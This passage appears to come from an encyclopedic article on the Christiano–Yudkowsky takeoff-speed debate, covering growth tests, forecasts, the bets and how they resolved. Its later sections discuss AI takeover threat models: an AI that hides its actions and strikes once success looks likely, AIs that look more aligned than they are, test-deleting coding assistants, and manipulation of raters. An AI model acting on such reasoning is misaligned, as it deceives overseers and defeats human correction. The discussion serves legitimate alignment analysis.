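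He concluded that cleverness brings economic rewards only when there is enough of it to get around the rules. For example, governments had shut out e-gold, an early online currency, so improving it by 10 percent would have achieved nothing, and somebody had to invent Bitcoin. An AGI would go much further, since it could build its own factories, perhaps at the scale of molecules, without selling anything to anyone or asking for a licence.

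The doubling-time test is hard to apply to Yudkowsky's view. He was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system in a few days as the first one-year doubling of output. As Scott Alexander remarked in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, measuring output would then require putting dollar prices on whatever machines create for their own purposes after humanity is gone.

### Where faster growth would start

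Christiano did not understand why Yudkowsky kept bringing up houses and healthcare. He said neither is central to the start of explosive growth, whether the takeoff is fast or slow. Asked where AI could change the economy, he listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. Some governments might refuse to let people build these things, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would.

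Yudkowsky answered that the whole developed world rejects open borders, more consistently than countries could ever manage on purpose. This shows that nearly every government can make the same costly choice. It is weaker evidence about chips, because many governments subsidize that industry. Because the test concerns world output, a few large permissive countries could also be enough to pass it.

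In the second long exchange between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra pointed out that Google already used machine learning to divide work among its own AI chips. Yudkowsky objected that this use would soon reach its limit. Cotra agreed, but said her point was that nobody had stopped it, and she expected nobody to stop later behind-the-scenes improvements either. Yudkowsky saw more economic potential in a much better Codex, but doubted that ten times as many programmers would raise world output much. He admitted he could easily be wrong.

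Christiano said that Google already accounted for about 1 percent of the American economy, and that in his scenario Google and its peers would account for 10 to 20 percent. He also expected hardware and software, including research and manufacturing, to reach 10 to 20 percent of output by the time AI took over the work of improving AI. He thought alien accountants visiting Earth at that point would assign those companies more than 80 percent of the economy's value, because they would see what was coming.

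This led Yudkowsky to concede that if computing made up 2.5 percent of world output and then quadrupled, the growth would feel much more like part of a runaway process, even if total output rose by only 10 percent. (The rise would in fact be 7.5 percent, since computing would grow from 2.5 to 10 units in an economy that started at 100.) World output had never seemed very relevant to him, because twice as much hardware might bring AGI forward by only about three months. Christiano guessed that a doubling of computing was worth about a year of software progress.

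The example favours Christiano more than it first appears to. If computing quadrupled every year and the rest of the economy did not grow, world output would grow by 7.5 percent in the first year, 28 percent in the second and 87 percent in the third. A sector can therefore grow explosively while world output growth looks nearly normal, but only for a year or two. For Yudkowsky's forecast to hold, the boom has to end within that time, either because it runs into limits or because the world ends.

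Christiano proposed a bet on a lower threshold. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude rebounds from a pandemic, and said 10 percent growth was compatible with his model. But if AI had clearly caused the growth, he would agree that it looked like the beginning of what Christiano had predicted. They never settled the terms, partly because the bet could not resolve in Yudkowsky's favor before the world ended.

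Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed applying the test to single industries. Yudkowsky asked what it would mean if chip factories became increasingly automated but chips got no cheaper and the sector hardly grew. Christiano said that if automation halved the human work in an industry, he would be a little surprised to see costs fall by only half as much as the savings implied, and more surprised if they didn't fall at all. Such a comparison could show whether regulation and slow adoption were offsetting the gains from automation, and could do so well before an effect appeared in world output.

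### What output leaves out

World output can hide large advances in AI, partly because of how statisticians measure growth. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the same basket of goods costs 55 percent of what it did. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs just over 50 percent. By this measure output roughly doubles in either case, although the second involves a far greater change in what AI can do. Christiano accepted that world output is a rough measure. He used money because he knew of no other general way to tell whether people cared about an advance, and because it avoided arguments about such things as whether the makers of Go programs had faced serious competition.

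In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that output is the wrong measure for predicting the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Certain AI abilities will speed up growth after some delay, and certain abilities will bring about the point of no return after another delay. He sees no reason for the two events to happen together unless the abilities and the delays are both closely related.

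He gives several ways the point of no return could come first. Speeding up the economy probably takes years of building factories and AI that is cheaper than human workers. One very capable AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be useless for that, but it might guide a political faction to power. A misaligned AI might not need to seize anything, because it could help convince governments that its safety measures work and that the researchers who want more of them are paranoid. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI secret and off the market.

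Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, while world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850, long after it was clear who would dominate the world. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, which shows only that power can shift before growth does.

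He also describes two futures in which the test gives the wrong answer. In one, companies earn huge profits from AI, everyone is alarmed, and smaller failures give plenty of warning, but new technology takes years to spread through the economy. An AI neutralizes its opponents during that delay, and growth later goes from 3 percent to 300 percent a year without stopping at 30. This counts as fast under the test, although people saw it coming. In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and suddenly produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy, so output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This counts as slow, although the decisive moment came with little warning.

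Kokotajlo would instead judge a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. He asks whether there are small failures to learn from, how varied the AIs are, how worried people are, how many projects are near the frontier, and how strange the world has become. These conditions are closer to Christiano's question of whether people would have to act in a world already in upheaval. But they have no common unit, and Kokotajlo accepts that his definition lacks precise criteria. Two people could live through the same five years and disagree about whether the takeoff had been slow, which the doubling test is meant to prevent.

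### Davidson's compute-based model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff more directly, as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Its model uses "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the quality of algorithms. A developer who uses ten times as much computing, and an algorithm that needs half as much for the same result, increases effective compute twentyfold.

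The crucial assumption is the size of the gap between those two levels. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20 percent system, and he interpolates for the levels in between. His central forecast is that crossing this gap takes about three years, which requires effective compute to grow about 22-fold a year on average. At that pace, a 100-fold gap would take a year and a half, and a million-fold gap four and a half years. The pace varies in the model because partly automated research speeds up the remaining work.

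Davidson's result supports Christiano's picture of a continuous but short takeoff. It does not show that the world would pass the doubling test, because "could readily automate" describes what AI can do, and companies may take years to use it. If regulation and habit delay adoption as much as Yudkowsky expects, AI could go through all of Davidson's stages while output grew at 3 percent a year.

### Growth in 2026

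In 2026 world output is still growing at about that rate. The International Monetary Fund's latest *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, puts growth for the year at 3.1 percent. Hou (2026), reporting on the forecasts in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives 3.5 percent for 2025 and 3.4 percent for 2027. At these rates output doubles every twenty to twenty-three years, much as it did when Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing.

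AI does affect the figures, mainly through spending on it. According to Hou, the IMF sees investment in AI and its hardware as a boost to demand, and says it remains to be seen whether AI will also raise productivity. Building a data centre adds to output even if using it never makes anyone more productive. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, says hopes for AI profits also raise share prices, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more.

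Much of the technology that American companies buy is imported, so some of their spending raises output in other countries. Hou reports that the IMF expects South Korea to grow by 3.3 percent in 2026, helped by foreign demand for its semiconductors. Yet world growth of 3.1 percent is still about 16 percentage points below the annual rate needed for output to double in four years.

Yudkowsky predicted ordinary growth, but Christiano's model also predicts it until shortly before the takeoff. In the table for AI output that triples every year, AI adds only 2.4 percent to total output in the first year, and four years later output is doubling annually. Growth of 3 percent is therefore consistent with both a world in which growth is about to climb and one in which it will stay flat until a sudden end. Christiano did say that AI that looked very smart but added little value would favour Yudkowsky's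 view. World growth of 3.1 percent is consistent with that, though the strong investment in AI that the IMF describes looks more like Christiano's forecast.

Each further year of ordinary growth makes a very early takeoff less likely to pass the test, however gradually AI itself improves. If the first one-year doubling takes place in 2029, output would have to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. If the IMF is right about the first three of those years, output would have to grow by 81 percent in 2028. If the one-year doubling comes in 2031 instead, growth of about 25 percent a year from 2028 to 2030 would be enough. Christiano had seen this problem in 2021. When Yudkowsky asked what would follow if all hell broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055, Christiano said that his prediction would have been wrong if that meant machines enclosing the Sun, but not if it only meant that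 things felt crazy.

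## The participants' other predictions and how they came out

World output may not show which of the two views is right until very late, so the participants also looked for events that might show it sooner. On September 21, 2021, Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, wages, the size of industries and the price of computing. After hours of talk, they had not agreed on a bet. They later agreed on one, about a mathematics contest. They also made many looser forecasts that anyone can now compare with what happened.

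### Why bets were hard to find

Christiano and Yudkowsky each thought the world of 2021 already fit his own view. To predict the next few years, each would start from existing trends or from the estimates of superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, so their numbers would be nearly the same. In Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky offered one prediction of his own. He said the time AI takes to go from barely doing a task to beating every human at it would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano was keen to bet on this. But Yudkowsky expected that someone would collect past figures on these times, Christiano would extend that trend too, and the two would agree again.

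Cotra proposed choosing a set of benchmarks and betting on how many would improve faster than the growth in model size implied. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the idea later that week, Yudkowsky liked it in principle but doubted they could agree on terms. He expected most individual benchmarks to stay on trend for a while, partly because researchers work to raise the scores they publish. He also expected surprises, but said he could not predict where they would occur, just as he could not have picked out Go in 2015.

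Timing was a worse obstacle, because Yudkowsky's most distinctive claims concern the last stage before a catastrophe, and nobody can collect on a bet after that. As Christiano put it, "you don't get to win until doom". Yudkowsky could easily name events that would support Christiano's view, such as Tesla preparing to build a factory that could duplicate itself, including its chips and solar panels. He found it harder to name events that would support his own, so he asked Christiano for some. Christiano suggested AI that could run a factory-building factory but that hardly anyone used, AI that could replace programmers but attracted little investment, or a DeepMind demonstration worth ten times what DeepMind spent on research.

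As a fallback, Yudkowsky suggested that they each say what they expected of the next three years and have somebody check afterwards. An event they both expected would count for neither of them.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best high school students, with six problems over two days. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano first thought this was out of reach, then looked up past problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano published their final odds of less than 8 percent for him and more than 16 percent for Yudkowsky. To count, the AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the contest's time limits.

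Christiano scored the bet in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the probability that each man had given to the actual result:

| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | About 1/8 of a bit to Christiano |

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true. Taken literally, one bit means someone who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano thought this would be too strong, because neither had considered the question very carefully.

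He had also given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). The second exception applied in 2024, when DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard and solved problem 6 but failed on problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, and both gold-winning models failed to solve it. Christiano was therefore right about the hardest problems, but he gets no credit for this because Yudkowsky had not given odds on them.

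The gold medal's implications for takeoff are less clear. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that progress depends on when people make a serious engineering effort rather than on gradual scaling. He also expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent. But in the same post he said that the bet tested little about continuity, because theorem proving had hardly any trend to extend, few people had invested in it, and it had little economic value.

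Many people besides Yudkowsky also disagreed with Christiano about the bet. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16 percent, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy. Before the 2025 contest, he commented on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. His main worry had been that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year with easy problems. Instead, language models won gold by writing proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

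### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Yudkowsky proposed it as a test because a proof would earn almost no money. He thought an AI proof could easily come before any economic upheaval, and he suspected that Christiano's view did not imply any particular time for it.

Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7 percent a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90 percent. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he was confident that there would be no such growth, but not that there would be a proof. He gave a 40 percent chance of a proof before the end of the world if only about five years remained, because people in a rush might not get around to it, and a 65 percent chance if there was more time.

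Christiano soon played down his figure. He said a proof would be "not that surprising", because formal mathematics was perhaps in the middle of the range of useful things AI might do and an obvious approach already seemed to be working. He added that growth of 7 percent would come late enough to leave plenty of time for a proof.

The proof, made with AI, came in November 2026, when world output was growing by about 3 percent a year. So an event that Christiano had given a one-in-three chance seems to have happened, although the two men never said how much human help an "automated" proof could have. Yudkowsky scores higher than Christiano by about a quarter of a bit if we use his 40 percent figure, and by almost one bit if we use the 65 percent figure.

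Either way, on Yudkowsky's view, the result is little evidence of how near AGI is. He warned in 2021 that existing kinds of machine learning might settle the hypothesis while large algorithmic gaps still separated them from AGI. He could also imagine a proof mattering for a reason unrelated to growth. It might stun Jeff Bezos into putting $50 billion into the next model, and that model might end the world.

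### Spending on AI

Yudkowsky said an outside observer should start to weakly suspect that Christiano was right once spending on a particular AGI project passed $50 billion. He thought spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps twenty times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano considered $100 billion for a single model only slightly high. He guessed that the entire effort to build transformative AI, including chip factories, data centres and research, would cost around $10 trillion, though he had already read Yudkowsky's figure.

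These marks are hard to apply because Yudkowsky sometimes spoke of a project and sometimes of a single model. In the comments on the Olympiad bet, he again listed $10 trillion spent on training one model as a sign that the world was developing as Christiano expected. Christiano replied that he didn't expect this until people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI, so neither of them should be surprised if nobody spends that much before then.

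A single company can now raise more than $50 billion at once. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had gone public in an offering of about $81 billion. But a company may not spend all the money it raises, and an AI company's spending covers training many models and running them for customers.

The chipmaker Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of the industry's scale. Its revenue for one quarter was $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). At that rate, data centres buy about $430 billion of its products a year. These sales cover many companies and uses, so they do not show the cost of any one training run. But $10 trillion for one model is still far off, since it equals more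 than twenty years of Nvidia's revenue at the current rate.

At the level of companies and the industry, AI investment and revenue look more like Christiano's forecast. In 2021 he put research on AI at roughly $10 billion a year and research on computer hardware at $100 billion, and expected investment to reach trillions. Yudkowsky called trillions in investment and revenue "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. One supplier's sales are still well short of trillions but have moved a long way towards that level. AI that can write programs has also attracted enormous investment, so one sign that Christiano suggested would point to Yudkowsky's world has not appeared. Still, Yudkowsky had said he would not be shocked if AGI came from a gigantic project, so this is only modest evidence against him.

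Christiano's prediction about Nvidia's margins was much worse. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he said that Nvidia sold its chips at ten times their cost because of its lead over competitors. He expected the lead to disappear, since Google had quickly caught up with its own chips, and computing to get cheaper as the markup shrank. He was willing to bet that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of the chipmaker TSMC, although he had just lost a similar bet. Over the previous year, his semiconductor shares had risen 50 percent and Nvidia's had risen 70 percent.

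Five years later, Nvidia's net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion, or 56 percent of its revenue. Net income also reflects research costs, taxes and investments, so it doesn't directly measure the markup on a chip. But competitors have clearly not reduced Nvidia to ordinary profits. Yudkowsky had called such a markup "pretty un-Paul-ish", because rivals ought to compete it away when so much money is at stake. He made no prediction of his own, so he gets no credit in the scoring. The miss weakens Christiano's assumption that rivals in a valuable field will catch up with the leader. It doesn't count against continuity, since a company can keep a large lead for years without a sudden jump in its technology.

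### Coding tools and automated research

Christiano expected coding assistants to improve gradually. He also guessed that Codex's income might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year.

Five doublings from $10 million come to $320 million, and the real growth has been much faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days, so about 530 such researchers would use $320 million of AI in a year. Not all of that use is coding, and OpenAI does not pay itself list prices, but the comparison shows how low the guess was. Yudkowsky's side of the bet would have been easy to win, because he had said he might be persuaded to take "literally anything else" against an exact forecast of Codex's development.

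Growth can be faster than Christiano expected without being abrupt. He had separated income from usefulness, and said that usefulness would rise smoothly, in steps set by when companies released new versions. OpenAI's figures for research allow a partial check. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

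AI is therefore automating AI research piece by piece, as Christiano predicted. Yudkowsky had thought AI doing all of the research sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world. He also would not have been surprised if a powerful prototype had appeared when AI had automated little research, either because earlier versions were useless for research or because large companies had failed to adopt them. At OpenAI, at least, earlier versions have been useful and the company has adopted them.

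In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about why general intelligence might be of little use until late in its development. Yudkowsky compared AI development to an imaginary business that breeds fast runners. It would have invested in cheetahs and ignored early humans, because humans could not outrun a cheetah until they were intelligent enough to build vehicles. By then, they had nearly taken over the world. Investors might likewise fund profitable robots and neglect the research that leads to AGI.

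Christiano answered that this was the wrong job to ask about. He cared about when AI could replace the people who design better robots, not when it would make a better robot itself. Evolution offers no comparison here, because early humans could not help natural selection produce better cheetahs, whereas an AI company can use a mediocre AI in its own research. Yudkowsky replied that AI replacing people as designers sounded as if the world was about to end or already had. The OpenAI figures support Christiano on this point, since AI began doing useful research while it still failed at more than half of these tasks.

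But one of Christiano's own forecasts now looks doubtful. Yudkowsky asked him what should not happen before a four-year doubling of world output, and Christiano's examples included automated researchers that could do machine-learning experiments from 2020 without human input. Experiments of that period are small by current standards, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". If that intern can do what Christiano described, it has arrived while world output is still growing at its usual pace. He allowed that such systems might appear at the start of the four-year doubling, so he could still be right if growth is about to rise steeply. Otherwise, AI has become good at research earlier, relative to its effect on the economy, than he expected.

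### EfficientZero and transformers

Christiano also predicted the size of algorithmic jumps. He said that within a few years he would be surprised if any clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on computing. He meant innovations that take little work compared with the total already put into a problem. By his definition, one startup's $100 million idea would count if a hundred such startups were searching with $10 billion between them.

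Yudkowsky thought he would very probably win such a bet, and asked about the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Christiano checked the original paper's translation results, which seemed to show that the transformer needed about a hundred times less computing for English to German and ten times less for English to French. He said this surprised him and counted against his view. He thought the advantage was smaller elsewhere, and guessed that in language modelling it was only about threefold over the older kind of network with continued improvements.

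He kept the prediction because he expected such gains to shrink as fields grew. He said that if teams of 10 to 20 people were still getting hundredfold savings when transformative AI was close, the world would be very different from what he expected. He would also count it as significant evidence against his view if DeepMind beat Google's other AI laboratory tenfold at translation in the following year.

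The participants looked most closely at EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. It built on DeepMind's MuZero, which had trained on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky posted the result as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of modern AI, because he thought such programs were the most relevant to AGI and that DeepMind had worked hard on them.

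The improvement looks 2,000-fold from these two numbers, but MuZero had also reached higher scores with its extra frames. Rohin Shah pointed out that EfficientZero's scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best for the same small number of frames. Yudkowsky replied that a ratio of scores meant little, and that one should ask how many frames the older program would need to reach the same scores. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that it would need about four times as many.

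Christiano found EfficientZero's result unremarkable. He guessed that the methods had improved fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and now fourfold again. DeepMind had not designed MuZero to learn from so little data, and a small academic group held the previous record. EfficientZero combined that group's method for predicting what happens in a game with MuZero's method for searching for good moves, a natural step for anyone willing to do the programming. DeepMind turned out to have a similar result, in which this combination alone gave about a twofold gain. Christiano said he would have been more surprised if DeepMind had already made a comparable effort and failed. He would have given a new project of the same size only a 10 to 20 percent chance of big progress.

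Richard Ngo thought this might be a problem for Christiano's view, because if learning from little data is an important step towards AGI and DeepMind had neglected it, then people were not working hard on everything that matters. Christiano replied that mastering Atari in two hours was unlike anything humans do or anything anybody would pay for. But he accepted that his view depends on transformative AI coming from well-funded work. He expected far more people to work on the technology leading to it than worked on language modelling in 2021, and he thought learning Atari quickly was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be.

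Holden Karnofsky then asked why the argument had not stopped as soon as they heard the fourfold estimate. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have. He said a fourfold gain over two years was the usual speed of software improvement, while a tenfold gain could drive the sort of abrupt takeoff he had in mind. He later told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point". Both stressed that the point was small and that the size of EfficientZero's gain was still uncertain.

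Later innovations are harder to score, as Yudkowsky had expected. He doubted that anyone would publish the comparison for very expensive models. He also thought that old methods tend to stop improving, so no amount of extra computing would let them catch up and there would be no ratio to measure.

Yudkowsky had predicted that making models larger would not be enough and that AGI would take at least one more big idea, perhaps two to four. Christiano had expected larger models to be sufficient, perhaps with a change in what they are trained to do. The most obvious candidate since then for either the big idea or the change in training is training language models to reason at length before they answer, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. One trader on the Olympiad market page remarked that models apparently needed no special training in mathematics, only more time for hard problems. Reasoning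 could be what either man had in mind, but it is not an example of an outsider overtaking many competitors, because it came from one of the largest laboratories and others soon developed their own versions.

### Guesses about 2024

In November 2021, Yudkowsky also asked Christiano for quick guesses about 2024:

| Question | Christiano's guess | Result by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Could a customer hire an artist who spoke no English and talk through a translation program? | Yes, in text, about as well as through a good bilingual typist; speech would be slower and cost more | Yes, in text |
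| Would Tesla have fully self-driving cars? | 1 in 3 | No, drivers still had to supervise them |
| If not, would Waymo serve about half of the big American cities? | 10% | No, only a few |

These were good guesses, but Yudkowsky had not predicted anything different. He too expected machine translation to be within reach, and worried only that people might fail to notice.

He also made an unusual guess that if AGI had still not arrived by 2031, AI companions might be a loud source of moral panic and a hundred-billion-dollar industry. The panic has already begun. Character.AI, a companion service once valued at more than $1 billion, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

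### Progress before the final stage

From 2021 to 2026 AI improved very quickly, but no system went from having little effect to having decisive power in a single step. Even in mathematics, where progress was faster than Christiano expected, people could follow it as it happened. A theorem prover was solving some high school contest problems in early 2022, AI reached silver-medal standard in 2024 and gold in 2025, and the Riemann hypothesis followed sixteen months later. Both men had expected this sort of progress to take years rather than decades.

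How much these five years without a decisive jump favour Christiano depends on how likely Yudkowsky thought such a period was. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Christiano gave it a 95 percent chance and Yudkowsky gave it 80 percent. Someone who began with equal confidence in both should now favour Christiano by 95 to 80, or about 54 percent to 46. The shift is small because, in this example, Yudkowsky also thought such a period was likely. If he had expected decisive jumps every year or two, the same five years would have counted heavily against him.

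He also described a catastrophe that would barely show up in any of these measurements. During the EfficientZero discussion, he was drafting a story about the end of the world that began with a technique for training large networks ten times faster. After Karnofsky questioned him about it, he changed the beginning so that a laboratory publishes what looks like a 20 percent improvement. Another project adapts it and finds that its AI can now keep learning from experience as it runs, which it could not do at all before. The AI may progress slowly at first, with people's help, but its gains then start to build on one another.

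Christiano would expect somebody to have built a worse version of that AI years earlier and found it worth paying for. He bases this on his general argument about how technology develops. The 2021 forecasts cannot confirm it, because in Yudkowsky's story benchmark scores, spending and the automation of research could all have stayed on trend until the paper came out.

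## Whether earlier systems can prepare anyone for the first critical one

Engineers usually learn to make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that this method stops working at the first critical system, because nobody could correct a failure there. They disagreed about how much useful practice people would get beforehand. Developers could test their alignment methods on something very like the critical system if takeoff is continuous, but only on something quite different if it is abrupt. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation on capability gains, Soares suggested that much depended on whether there would be a "longish regime of pre-scary cognition", during which researchers could study fairly harmless AIs for long enough to be ready for the dangerous kind.

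Even a continuous takeoff might allow few chances to practice near the end. Suppose a team needs six weeks to notice a failure, diagnose it and retrain the model. In Christiano's rough timetable, the first doubling takes six months and each later one is shorter. The team would get about four rounds of practice during the first doubling, two during the second and one during the third. After that, the systems would change faster than the team could fix them.

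### Why a gradual rise may give little warning

In his response to "Takeoff Speeds", Yudkowsky granted that an AI able to hide everything it does from its programmers will come after one that can hide only 95 percent of it. But he argued in Yudkowsky and Christiano that the earlier AI might come only two hours before, and that it would do nothing suspicious anyway because it would not want to get caught.

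Suppose an AI wants to control the world and loses everything if people catch it trying. If it expects a 90 percent chance of success by waiting, it will wait as long as its chance of succeeding immediately is lower than that. That chance might rise steadily from 10 to 89 percent over several years without its operators recording any attempts. At 91 percent it would act, so its behaviour would change suddenly even though its ability had grown smoothly.

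This result depends heavily on what the AI gains by waiting. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that an AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10 percent chance of success if it expected more powerful AIs later. Its developers might be about to replace it with a model that has different goals, leaving it almost no chance if it waits. It would then probably try early and fail, which would warn people. Yudkowsky's argument works best for an AI that expects to stay in use, or that expects its successors to want the same things.

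He also thought people would misread the behavior of weaker systems. An AI that only partly understands its situation might learn to avoid some actions its operators would object to, and he expected the operators to be delighted that it knew what was bad. Suppose a coding assistant stops deleting the tests that its programs fail. It may have learned that users want working programs, or only that users notice missing tests. It would behave the same way in both cases until it found a way to cheat that users wouldn't notice.

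He also did not think an alarming incident would necessarily help. If the operators got scared and stopped to align the AI, he expected them to fail and somebody else to go ahead without them.

### Why alignment might carry over less readily than ability

In November 2021, Rohin Shah tried to find out why Yudkowsky was so confident of disaster. In Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah said he usually agreed that guaranteeing safety would require solving each problem Yudkowsky raised, but he did not see why leaving one unsolved made death nearly certain.

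Shah wondered whether the explanation lay in the idea of having to succeed on the first try, which can mean two things. One is that if people fail to align the first superintelligence they can't control, they die. Shah thought this was clearly true. The other is that nothing they do with controllable systems will tell them much about that superintelligence. He mostly disagreed with this, but he could think of three arguments for it:

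- Weaker systems may respond well to alignment methods only because they lack the core of general intelligence.
- They may already be misaligned and behave well in order to survive until they can rebel.
- A fast takeoff may leave little time to study the most similar systems that are still safe.

Yudkowsky replied that people do learn something from early failures. In the 1950s, researchers on the Dartmouth project hoped to make great progress on AI in one summer. They learned from their failure that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to build AGI in 1957.

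Yudkowsky's main argument concerned an AI's move from safe work to dangerous work. Shah imagined an AI that learns to answer emails and social media posts while users rate its replies. Yudkowsky pointed out that this training has to happen while the AI is too weak to do damage and people can still judge its work. He said somebody then has to use the AI for something powerful enough to save the world, such as building nanomachines, which is very different from answering email. He expected the AI's skill at reaching goals to carry over to the new task, but not its corrigibility, meaning the motives that keep it from resisting or harming people who built it slightly wrong and want to correct it.

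Soares had tried to explain this difference with the example of a plan to send a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it. The reasoning that produces a good plan also leads naturally to stopping people from filling the room with fog. Nearly every task rewards such reasoning, so training keeps strengthening it. He thought human values were different because they are not built into the tasks, they have no simple boundary, and training affects them much less directly.

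Shah did not think unfamiliar conditions were enough to predict failure. He said nobody would accept that training a robot to drive only blue cars ensures it will drive red ones badly. He saw no particular reason for the email-answering AI to be safe with nanomachines, but no very strong reason for it to be unsafe. He thought an AGI would already understand human concepts from its earlier training, so he would not be shocked if further training attached its goals to the right ones. He also thought text on the internet contained a good deal of information about human values.

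Shah complained that some of the answers he got were circular. When he asked why an AI would have bad goals, he often heard that a capable AI with bad goals would see people as an obstacle. Yudkowsky had run out of energy by then and did not answer until February 2022.

He gave two reasons. The first was that training an AI towards one goal can give it other goals that lead to the same behaviour during training. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet people built Moon rockets without caring much about having as many descendants as possible. The second was that people can't show an AI exactly what they want. Their ratings contain systematic mistakes, and an AI that learned precisely what earns a high rating would learn that manipulating the raters does too.

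The two reasons are stronger together, because an AI may have a bad goal whether it fails to learn the ratings or learns them perfectly. But neither reason shows that researchers can't find these faults in a weak system. Yudkowsky had some hope that they could. Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, was trying to teach a model to recognize violence in text written by GPT-3. He thought that if the researchers then changed the text enough, they might see what the model had learned instead of "nonviolence".

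Yudkowsky was more doubtful that people would be practising on the right kind of AI. Shah proposed having two copies of a language model debate each other in front of a human judge, starting with easy questions and working up to plans for saving the world. Yudkowsky expected models trained only on text, up to a hypothetical GPT-5, to be poor at designing new technology. In his scenario, another hypothetical system called "Living Zero", which had learned from games and never stopped learning, would meanwhile be ending the world.

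This expectation looks weaker now that language models have won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and complete research tasks at OpenAI. If the first critical system descends from today's language models, experiments on those models are more likely to apply to it. Yudkowsky had allowed for this possibility, saying that modest design changes might let a system still called GPT-5 learn the deeper patterns of thought, but that it would then go wrong in the same ways as Living Zero.

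### The two essays of 2022

Yudkowsky set out his position more fully in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He wrote that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but that practically all the danger comes from having no second chance with a stronger system. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would figure out within a hundred years which ideas work.

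He doubted that the information would be enough, partly because some problems, such as an AI deliberately looking more aligned than it is, do not arise naturally in weak systems. If this problem appears about as early as the typical one, about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear later. Others may appear only when an AI sees a real chance to defeat its makers, and by then a mistake is fatal. He also expected many safeguards to fail at about the same time when AI ability rose sharply.

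Researchers could try to produce the later problems early. To succeed, they would have to foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce it in a weak system, and find a solution that still works in a strong one. Suppose there are ten such problems and each of these three steps has a 90 percent chance of success. Researchers would then have a 73 percent chance of solving any one problem, but only a 4 percent chance of solving all ten. This calculation may be too pessimistic because it treats the problems as independent. A single good method, such as a reliable way to read an AI's intentions from its internal activity, might solve most of them.

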